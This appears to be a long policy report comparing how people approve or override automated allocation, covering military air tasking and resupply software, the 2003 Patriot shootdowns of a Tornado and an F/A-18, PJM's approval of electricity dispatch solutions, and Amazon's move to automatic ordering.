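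For air tasking, the study recommends automating the allocation of aircraft and support to missions. It compares this to how FedEx, UPS and Amazon use software to assign parcels to vehicles and reschedule them when urgent ones arrive. Software could produce an allocation in minutes, and review and revision might take a few hours. The current process takes 12 to 18 hours, an estimate the study draws from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. A three-hour process would save 9 to 15 hours but still leave a cycle of at least 57 hours, so a much shorter cycle would require speeding up the other stages too.

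Parcel delivery is a fair comparison for the scheduling algorithms but a weaker one for the information they need, because no enemy attacks UPS vans or hides their destinations. The paper acknowledges that UPS does not deliver through contested territory. It also leaves the choice of weapons and detailed mission tactics to experienced people, citing doubts that the software could do this reliably.

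Planners spend the 12 to 18 hours building the allocation, not just reviewing it, and learn about its weak points as they go. A reviewer who receives a finished plan starts without that knowledge. The cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and the time available to review each mission depends as much on staffing as on software. If a plan contained 300 missions, one reviewer with three hours could spend 36 seconds on each, while ten reviewers dividing the missions could spend six minutes on each.

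The study notes that commanders could use the time saved in ammunition planning to respond faster, or to review plans more thoroughly and explore alternatives. It also warns that capable software may lead them to underestimate the people and time that difficult judgements require. Speeding up one part of a process does not speed up all of it. A headquarters that removes its planners may also struggle when the software fails.

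The study also identifies risks involving the remaining reviewers. People who hand more thinking to AI tools tend to score lower on tests of critical thinking, although that correlation does not show which causes which. Automation bias may also lead officers to stop double-checking if they believe that the software "already cross-checks everything". Confidence scores offer limited protection, because AI classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers, and tools generally cannot warn users when their output is likely to be unreliable.

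The authors suggest better interfaces, training and certification for operators, continued testing, and narrow roles for language models. These measures would help, but none of them sets aside time for review. A commander could do that by setting a minimum number of reviewers and review hours before introducing the software, while the old workload is still available for comparison.

### The data problem

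Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that access to data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. In their example, a target requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. But the pilots need a specific qualification to use that weapon, and the squadron keeps their records. Unless that information reaches the software, somebody has to ask whether the pilots are qualified.

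Parcel companies can automate their schedules because they keep current information about their vehicles, warehouses and staff in one place. The US military has made good progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of its own forces, but much less in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers, spare parts and pilots' qualifications, which individual units often treat as local administrative records.

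Units have some reason to be reluctant to share their data, since others may misread a record, miss its limitations or find errors in it. The authors accept these concerns but argue that the people who hold the data should help design the system instead of restricting access. They also see new support from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who in January 2026 ordered the armed services to maintain catalogues of their data and the means of accessing it. A Pentagon review had called for common data standards 20 years earlier, so an order alone may not be enough.

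In DART's time, Berliner and colleagues predicted that easier access to planning data might create a need to make it more accurate and consistent. A planner who edits a bad record by hand may catch the mistake, but software can use that record in thousands of calculations and spread the error through the whole plan before anyone checks it.

### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Public information about current tools is incomplete, partly because some are classified. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list several Air Force projects but believe that only one, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite, is connected to live data at working air operations centers. The Air Force is developing this cloud-based software to replace the Theater Battle Management Core System and has deployed it at selected centers.

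The other projects cover smaller parts of the work. ARTIV is an AI tool meant to speed up complex airlift planning, and Puckboard schedules aircrews. The Intelligent Pairing Assistant matches requests for intelligence with the aircraft and sensors that could collect it. None of the tools on the list appears to manage the whole air tasking cycle. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) also reports Air Force experiments with AI in logistics and personnel management.

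The Army's Software Factory is working on LOG TAK, a digital replacement for the unreliable stock reports. Army engineers are developing tools to assess routes, including off-road and contested ones. These projects would supply the information that automated resupply needs, but would not decide which unit gets the shells.

It is much harder to establish who approves these tools' output. The study lists their functions but not the approval step. The clearest account concerns Maven, which uses management by consent: it passes targets and firing orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. The same rule may not cover an airlift schedule or a crew roster.

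The Air Force is preparing for AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The permissions will determine whether an agent may only suggest moving a tanker or may also send the order. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that experts worry about fast, reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight. This gives commanders a reason to shorten their reviews, even if taking longer would produce a better plan.

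### Choice or poor data

People still build these plans largely because the data are poor, and software cannot safely allocate pilots or trucks whose records it cannot read. This is enough to explain why planners kept doing the work, even without a general policy in favour of human judgement.

The need to gather data by hand does not explain why human approval lasted, because a person can also approve a plan built entirely by software. The US military was willing to automate some lethal decisions. In the 1980s it deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched on that mode. Those systems received radar data continuously and had very little time to act, whereas air tasking relied on scattered records and followed a three-day timetable.

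Maven provides some evidence that human approval can be a choice. It gives artillery staff far better data than a collection of spreadsheets, yet a person must still approve its firing orders. There is no equivalent evidence for transport and resupply. A commander would also have to approve the proposed ammunition drafts, but this is only a design, and commanders have not yet had to follow it while units were running short of shells.

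A headquarters could easily relax the rule by letting small ammunition orders go out automatically, as a factory can with purchase orders, and raising the limit when its staff fell behind. Each order would carry less obvious risk than an air strike, but shells sent to one battery are unavailable to another. A series of small automatic deliveries could determine which unit was able to fight before a commander had reviewed any of the orders.

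## Patriot air defence in the 2003 Iraq war

The crew of a Patriot air defence battery may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, whereas staff who plan air strikes start three days ahead. The US Army intended Patriot for use against aircraft and later adapted it to also intercept ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

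### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van from which two people control engagements. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and compares its flight path with stored criteria to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery also sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

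If the track looks like a ballistic missile, the computer predicts where the missile will land. This helps rank the threats, because a battery has a limited number of interceptors and should not waste one on a missile that will hit empty desert. A US Central Command spokesperson quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* said Patriot units held their fire on six Iraqi missiles in 2003 because of where they were predicted to land. Matching a launcher to each remaining threat is a small instance of the weapon-target assignment problem.

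The crew's job is to add information the radar cannot supply, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and to apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), the system launches an interceptor only after the operator authorises it. In automatic mode (management by exception), the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

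John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, so its computer has more chances to misidentify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic engagements, and the apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles persuaded the Army to rely on it.

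Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode gives the crew few ways to control an engagement other than stopping it. A veto also doesn't help when the computer misses a real threat. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, reports that Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch.

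### What the 2003 figures measure

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas assigned to Patriot, and Patriot units engaged all nine. The board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles harmed coalition forces. The rate of friendly aircraft shootdowns, which the military calls fratricides, varies greatly with the denominator used.

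| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Threatening missiles that Patriot stopped | 8 of 9, plus 1 probable |
| US Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| The same, with an incident involving an F-16 added | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Coalition flights that Patriot shot down | 2 of about 41,000 (0.005%) |

The 18% is the Army's figure, which Hawley (2007) calls unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Ding's 25% includes an incident two days after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting nobody. Since Patriot did not fire in that incident, the Army's figure is the better measure of how often its launches went wrong.

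Two of the eleven engagements were errors, but that share does not measure how often the computer mistook aircraft for missiles. If Iraq had fired 90 threatening missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have made up about 2% of engagements. The board estimated that there were 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate produced a large share of false targets. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but a crew that knew this ratio would have had good reason to doubt a lone missile symbol.

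### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

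The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many kinds in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. An operator cannot tell from a missile symbol on a screen how broad the criteria are.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. The crew might have had time for a radio call in one minute, but not in ten seconds. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the threat had been real, it could have killed the Patriot crew while they waited.

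The Patriot crew also had little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too. Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war and in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

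It is not clear which firing mode the battery was using. The British account and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) both say the crew fired the missile, which suggests consent. But the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's general operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley treats both shootdowns as consequences of automatic operation. Neither the British summary nor the board's gives the position of the mode switch. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", but the British inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters. If an operator did authorise the launch, management by consent failed because almost all the operator's evidence came from the computer that had made the mistake.

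### The F/A-18 and the standby order

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a chance to check again before each launch. In effect, this turned management by exception back into management by consent, because the system could no longer fire unless someone acted.

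On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what followed. The battalion's command centre also took the track for a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

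The second report may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. When two nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, which Ding calls "ghost tracks". Hawley also blames radar interference. If they are right, the second radar may have helped cause the error.

An E-3 early-warning aircraft had reported both jets as friendly, but Patriot had not linked its own unidentified tracks to those reports, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations. CNA also found that the operator responsible had not examined the track information before giving the order that led to the launch.

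In Hawley's account, that order was "Bring your launchers to ready." The tactical director at the command centre wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired within seconds. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the leading F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

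The accounts disagree about whether anyone approved the shot. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a later CNA study in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation without independently checking it. Hawley and the 2018 CNA study describe an automatic launch after the launchers' status changed. All four accounts may describe the same order, but if Hawley is right, the director approved the launch without meaning to.

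The standby rule let a person prevent a launch, but it was a poor way to permit one because the director had to release the launchers rather than accept or reject a particular track. The order to make them "ready" sounded like a preparatory step, and its effect depended on the batteries' mode, which was easy to forget under pressure. The procedure was also at most ten days old, and crews had trained mainly on fixed drills.

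A second look may still be useful. A prompt asking the director to approve that specific track would have made the decision explicit, and might have led someone to check the E-3's report. Standby may also have prevented other mistakes, since crews saw false missile tracks during the war, according to a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database.

Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first shootdown until it understood the cause. Doing so would have saved the F/A-18 but left troops without Patriot's protection while commanders feared chemical attacks.

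An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Why training affects who is in control

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why crews had trusted the computer so completely. Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed staff and watched crews train. The team found two main problems. Designers had automated functions without enough regard for the people who would supervise them, and crews relied too heavily on the automation. Hawley later said 35 years of work on Patriot had taught him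 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

To use a veto well, an operator has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army had also reduced crews' training and experience after 1991. The choice of mode probably makes little difference for an operator with that preparation, who is likely to approve the computer's mistake in semi-automatic mode and fail to stop it in automatic mode.

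Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, which later became *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), so the lesson was not drawn only in hindsight. But the lesson is based on a case study, and the team did not compare well-trained and poorly trained crews in the same situation.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the computer. Ding blames the way the Army bought Patriot more, since operators could test its software only when it was too late to change the basic design. The doubt about experience is persuasive for the Tornado, whose IFF equipment would have given no reply to even a skilled Patriot crew. Training seems more likely to have helped the F/A-18, because a friendly identification was available and the director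 misunderstood what the order would do.

By 2017 Hawley was less confident that training could solve the problem. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to do that job reliably.

### When automatic fire makes sense

According to *Appropriate autonomy* in Armed Forces Journal, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have fully automatic modes because operators may not be able to approve engagements fast enough in a mass attack. If 20 missiles arrived within a minute and an operator needed ten seconds to approve each engagement, approving them all would take 200 seconds, and most of the missiles would land before then. Hawley agrees that a mass attack can require automatic fire, but warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail.

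When most tracks are real missiles, as in a heavy attack, pausing to check one is more likely to cause deaths than prevent them. The Defense Science Board accepted that crews would need a largely automatic protocol in those conditions, but found it poorly suited to a month with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights.

The 2003 war was harder because crews had to identify the occasional fast missile in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The small number of missiles did not give crews more time for each one, because the time available depended on the missile's speed. People could exercise more control earlier, when they had time to think. CNA points to decisions about where to place the batteries, whether to set aside corridors for returning aircraft, and how to share tracks between units. A known corridor could have given the Patriot crew a reason to doubt the missile symbol even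 though the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the first change. After the F/A-18's loss, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that getting permission would take too long against many ballistic missiles, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so the rule was never really tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

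The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from full automation. The Army also tested a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, meant to give decision-makers a better picture of the airspace. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the computer's classifications.

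However, training did not become much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reported that when the Army tested upgraded software a few years after the war, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews were poorly trained, so this was not a fair trial of the new design. But crews made similar mistakes in later tests, particularly in situations they had not practised.

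A later Army manual quoted by Brookings allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews can use manual or automatic mode, and typically use automatic. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US AI policy group ARI, still lists Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

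The later rule, which requires human consent to fire on slower targets and allows automatic fire against faster ones, is sensible, but it works only if the computer classifies the target correctly. In 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so the rule would have allowed automatic fire at both aircraft.

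## Electricity dispatch and the operator who approves each solution

Dispatchers at PJM, which operates the largest US power grid, approve a new plan for its generators about every five minutes, day and night, whereas a Patriot crew may go weeks without a launch to approve. The dispatchers can't delay approval for long, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment.

### The cheapest plan the lines can carry

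The software behind these plans performs security-constrained economic dispatch. PJM's *Real-time Dispatch* (2022), a section of its tariff, defines this as the least costly way to meet demand and keep enough reserves under expected grid conditions. "Security-constrained" means the plan must not overload a line.

Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts (MW). Generator A, outside the city, can produce 200 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Generator B, inside the city, can produce 100 MW at $50. Generator A could supply everything for $3,000 an hour, but the line into the city can carry only 100 MW. If a and b are the two outputs, the software has to minimise 20a + 50b, subject to:

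- a + b = 150 (supply meets demand)
- 0 ≤ a ≤ 100 (the line limit, which is tighter than generator A's own limit)
- 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 (generator B's limit)

The answer is 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, at $4,500 an hour. The line limit also makes the price of electricity differ by location. One more megawatt would cost $20 an hour next to generator A but $50 in the city, where it has to come from B. PJM pays generators according to these local prices.

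The calculation for a real grid is much larger. According to *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch* (2023), even the simplest version has tens of thousands of variables and constraints, and standard software solves it in a few seconds. Sometimes the calculation does not clear an overload. In a training example from PJM (2024), a line stays above its limit, so the dispatcher has to call on another generator by hand.

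### What the dispatcher chooses and checks

PJM's software produces several solutions at a time, each for a different level of demand. The dispatcher sets these levels by adding megawatts to the demand forecast or subtracting them, an adjustment known as "load bias". According to *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), written for PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, the software ran every three minutes in early 2019 and solved three versions each time. Dispatchers lowered the forecast in 73% of cases, by 843 MW on average, and raised it in 15%.

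The dispatcher therefore influences the plan before there is anything to approve. Lowering the city's forecast by 10 MW would cut generator B's output to 40 MW and save $500 an hour. If the original forecast was right, the city would be 10 MW short.

Dispatchers judge mostly from experience whether the solutions make sense. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing*, a PJM presentation (Baizman, 2019), lists warning signs such as unusually high or low values, data alarms, and prices that do not fit the state of the grid. Dispatchers also look at total generation and at which lines have reached their limits, to see whether the right generators are changing output. If a faulty reading cut the line's limit to 60 MW, for example, generator B would jump from 50 MW to 90 MW for no apparent reason.

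In *EMS*, Shah (January 2024) reported that PJM's dispatch software took about 90 seconds to solve and 20 to 30 seconds to display the results. The operator then took two to two and a half minutes to review them and three seconds to approve. Generators receive their new output targets about ten seconds after approval. Approval also assigns reserves, and another program calculates prices from the approved solution.

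Electricity dispatch uses management by consent, in which the operator must approve each solution before it takes effect. If the operator withholds approval, generators keep following the last approved instructions, which become less accurate as demand changes.

### How many solutions dispatchers approved

Josyula's figures for January to May 2019 add up as follows:

| | All solutions | Solutions with a reserve shortage |
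|---|---|---|
| Solved | 242,076 | 2,341 |
| Approved | 62,252 (25.7%) | 28 (1.2%) |
| Used to set prices | 38,384 (15.9%) | 20 (0.9%) |

Each run produced three alternative solutions, so if dispatchers never approved more than one per run, they could approve at most 33% of solutions. On that assumption, they approved a solution from about 77% of runs, even though about three-quarters of all solutions went unapproved. Some of the other runs may have contained errors, and others may have arrived when the previous plan was still good enough, but the counts do not distinguish between these cases.

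A grid keeps spare capacity in reserve in case a generator fails, and prices rise sharply when the software cannot find enough of it. Dispatchers approved only 28 solutions with shortages, but would have approved about 600 if they had approved them as often as the rest. They may have had good reasons, since a shortage might appear only in the version with the highest demand or result from bad data. The monitor also counted a shortage whenever a solution fell short of a requirement 190 MW above the minimum. But the figures would also fit a reluctance to trigger high prices. Whatever the reason, the dispatchers' choices affected how much generators earned.

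### Prices for the wrong five minutes

Monitoring Analytics (2019) identified two faults in how PJM dispatched and priced electricity. First, dispatchers approved a solution every three and a half minutes on average, while the pricing program ran every five minutes. Every approved solution changed generators' instructions, but about 38% of the solutions were never used to set prices. Second, PJM applied prices to the wrong period.

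Monitoring Analytics (2019) gives a timeline for one solution. The software started at 8:48:00, the dispatcher approved the result at 8:51:10, and the pricing program ran at 8:51:30. The instructions set generators' output targets for 9:00, but PJM used the resulting price for the interval already under way, which ended at 8:55.

Suppose the city needs 95 MW at 8:55 and 105 MW at 9:00. The solution schedules generator B for 9:00, so the city's price becomes $50. Under the old rule, PJM would charge that price before 8:55, when generator A could still meet all the demand at $20. The price for generator B would be high before the grid needed it and might be different once it was running.

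The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM's markets, put another PJM pricing reform on hold in January 2020 because of this mismatch. In June, PJM made the simplest change itself by running the dispatch software every five minutes. *Enhancements to PJM Dispatch and Pricing* (DeVita, 2020) reported that the share of approved solutions used for pricing then rose from an average of 76% to 90%. The same filing asked FERC to let PJM match each price to the time its dispatch solution targeted. In the example, the $50 price would then apply to the interval ending at 9:00.

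Monitoring Analytics objected that this would make matters worse. The software gave generators ten minutes to reach a target but sent a new one after about five. Generator B would already be moving towards its 9:05 target while receiving the price for 9:00, and might earn more by ignoring the new instruction. Monitoring Analytics calculated that prices had matched current instructions 69.6% of the time under the old rule and would match them less than 10% of the time under the new one. PJM replied that each price should be compared with the instruction targeting the same time.

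FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2020) sided with PJM that October, calling the change an incremental improvement. The commission had to decide whether the proposal was reasonable, not whether it was the best available, so the order did not settle the monitor's wider complaint. The commission also encouraged PJM to continue its longer-term reforms.

PJM and the monitor then agreed on a joint design, which split the ten minutes in two. Under the manual published by PJM (2025), the software first estimates where each generator will be in five minutes:

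starting point = min(max(previous target, output − 5 × down rate), output + 5 × up rate)

If generator B is producing 50 MW and can change its output by 4 MW a minute, it can reach anything from 30 to 70 MW in five minutes. If its previous target was 65 MW, the software assumes the generator will reach it and plans the next five minutes from there. If the previous target was 80 MW, the software plans from 70 MW, the most the generator can reach. Grid operators in the Midwest, New York and the central states were already using a similar method, according to Baizman (2020).

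### The automatic deadline

The joint design originally set a deadline before each interval, after which the software would approve a solution itself if no dispatcher had done so (Baizman, 2021, *Five Minute Dispatch Long-Term Evaluation*). This change would have replaced management by consent with management by exception.

Monitoring Analytics did not think correcting prices required automatic approval. PJM's director of dispatch, Rebecca Carroll, was also wary of it. In an affidavit attached to DeVita's filing, Carroll cited a 2016 failure at another grid operator, where market software sent invalid instructions and dispatchers could not override them. Generation fell 3,227 MW short of what the operator owed the wider grid, and frequency dropped to 59.83 hertz, below the normal 60. Carroll concluded that more automation makes it easier for dispatchers to lose track of what is happening,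 and that they must be able to step in.

The 2016 failure is good evidence that dispatchers need a way to stop the software, but weaker evidence that they need to approve every solution. A system that acts without approval could still have a working override. Prior approval has the advantage that a reviewer who spots a bad plan can stop it before it goes out.

*Five Minute Dispatch* (Baizman, 2021) reports that by August 2021 PJM was preparing a "structured" approval process with exceptions, due to start on 1 November. The delayed pricing reform had a start date of 1 September 2021, according to Monitoring Analytics (2025).

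It is less clear whether the automatic deadline still applies. The dispatch timeline in PJM's 2025 manual does not include one or specify whether a person or the software approves solutions. It allows an interval to pass without an approved solution "for an operational reason", which would be odd if the software always approved one by a deadline. It also permits a second approval for the same interval in rare cases, such as when a generator fails. These provisions and the review time that Shah gave in 2024 suggest that a person still approves the solutions.

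PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) describes a manual revision, put to a vote in July 2026, that dealt only with customers who are paid to adjust their demand. Fernandez (2025) reported that PJM has been replacing its real-time dispatch software, so the 2024 timings may change.

The 2019 approval counts predate all these changes, so they cannot show how often dispatchers refuse a solution now. PJM (2026) reported shortage prices in 41 of the 8,928 five-minute intervals that July. This confirms that shortages reach the market, but it does not show how many shortage solutions the dispatchers passed over.

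### Adjustments every two seconds

Even a perfect five-minute plan will be slightly wrong a few seconds later, as people switch things on and off. Automatic generation control (AGC) corrects for this. Every two seconds it calculates the area control error, which combines unplanned flows to or from neighbouring grids with any deviation in frequency. It then signals certain generators to produce slightly more or less. In 2020 PJM counted each 0.1 hertz of deviation as 1,382 MW. If flows were on schedule but frequency fell by 0.02 hertz, the error would be about 276 MW, and AGC would signal generators to produce more.

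Operators do not approve the adjustments made by automatic generation control (AGC), which recalculates every two seconds, too quickly for a person to read the error, let alone assess it. These adjustments are also easier to leave to a machine because they respond to measurements, and the next measurement shows whether they worked. A dispatch solution, by contrast, relies on a forecast and can move the output of many generators in the wrong direction for several minutes.

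People still set limits on the faster system, automatic generation control (AGC). The dispatch solution determines which generators AGC may adjust, and AGC also passes on the solution's output targets. By approving the solution, the dispatcher authorises thousands of small changes in output that no one will review individually.

AGC has no approval step because of its speed, but speed does not explain why PJM has one for dispatch. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, also dispatches generators every five minutes, and its control-room procedure, which took effect on 1 July (ERCOT, 2026), has no step for approving a solution. The procedure is more explicit than PJM's manual about who does what. The software starts automatically every five minutes, or sooner if frequency strays too far, and usually finishes within 20 seconds. The operator watches for colour-coded warnings, checks that the solution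 is reasonable, and starts the software by hand if it fails to run.

ERCOT also found a kind of error that approval would probably miss. After it launched a new market design in December 2025, some solutions were not the cheapest available, according to its *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC B* (2026). Some generators were running below their most profitable level, and reserve awards were typically off by only a few megawatts. A dispatcher with two minutes to look for strange totals would have little chance of noticing these errors.

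PJM seems to have chosen manual approval more because of how it manages reliability than because of any technical need for it. Carroll based the case for manual approval on mandatory reliability standards, not on broader legal duties of human oversight for critical infrastructure. One of those standards requires PJM to recover from the loss of its largest generator within 15 minutes. Shah estimated that dispatch could take 10 to 15 minutes to reflect such a loss, so in an emergency dispatchers call for reserves without waiting for the next solution.

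### Judgment or routine

When grid conditions are stable, approval is probably close to routine. A dispatcher on a 12-hour shift would see 144 five-minute intervals, most of them much like the one before. Dispatchers use most of their judgment to set the load bias and notice when the forecast is wrong, for example because a storm has changed demand or a generator is not following its instructions.

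The repetition may encourage automation bias, but dispatchers, unlike Patriot crews, see the software's predictions all day and find out within minutes whether the grid behaved as expected. That should help them learn when to distrust the software, though PJM has published no figures on how many bad solutions they catch or how many good ones they reject. PJM could measure both by planting known errors in the simulator it already uses to train them.

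## Retail ordering at Amazon and Alibaba

A large online retailer places a separate order for each product, and often for each warehouse, so it has no single plan to approve like the one a PJM dispatcher approves for the whole grid. Amazon and Alibaba both first showed their buyers what the software recommended. Amazon began letting the software place orders itself in about 2014, and Alibaba did the same in 2020.

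### Amazon's forecasts as advice

Amazon's buyers were called vendor managers. The vendor manager for Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price, and placed the orders. By 2011 Amazon's revenue was nearly $48 billion, and senior managers could see that monitoring spreadsheets would soon stop working. There were too many products for any team to follow. Deepak Bhatia, who joined that year and later ran the company's supply-chain software, recalls in Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* that the groups managing stock already had an "illusion of control".

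TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, dates the push to automate buying to 2012. Staff called it Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who became Amazon's director of machine learning that November, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers. Amazon had 20 million products, and the methods failed for those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by replaying the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's staff.

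Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon put them into the vendor managers' ordering tools. This was an advisory system, in which managers saw a forecast of how many units each region would need and then decided what to buy.

Bhatia also describes randomised trials that ran for several months, starting with media products. Algorithms managed some of the products and staff managed the rest as before. People could still override the algorithms, but did so only a small percentage of the time. Amazon extended the method to groceries and other consumables. Random assignment makes this a much fairer test than a before-and-after comparison, although Amazon Science gives no figures for the results. Amazon changed one product category at a time, unlike Nike, which had switched over before its planners were ready.

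### Permission to overrule the software

According to Bhatia, when someone at a senior meeting in about 2014 proposed making these categories fully automatic, someone else replied, "All hell will break loose." Amazon went ahead anyway. Kantrowitz dates the change to 2015, when Project Yoda became "Hands off the Wheel". Both dates could be right if different categories changed at different times.

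Under Hands off the Wheel, the system placed orders by default. Senior managers set high targets for the share of retail staff's actions that the software should handle alone. They discouraged manual changes, some of which needed approval from a category manager, an executive with authority over a whole product line.

Suppose the software is set to order 1,000 units of a toy, and the toy's maker tells the vendor manager about a television campaign that should double sales.

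| | Forecast as advice | Hands off the Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| The manager does nothing | Nobody places an order | The software orders 1,000 |
| The manager wants 2,000 | The manager orders 2,000 | The manager has to justify the change and may need a senior manager's approval |

The software's orders no longer needed anyone's approval, though a person might need approval to correct them. When a manager looked at an order in time, this resembled management by exception, but with an extra obstacle to rejecting the order. Orders that no manager looked at in time were cases of autonomous allocation.

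*Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes the same shift based on interviews with current and former employees. At first, a manager who heard about a brand's marketing blitz could easily increase the order. Later, employees had to justify overriding the software, and the pressure to automate made them reluctant to try.

Requiring a reason for a change is defensible because it discourages changes based on a hunch, and a written explanation can help engineers find information that the software lacks. Trials at other retailers have tested whether people's changes improve orders on average.

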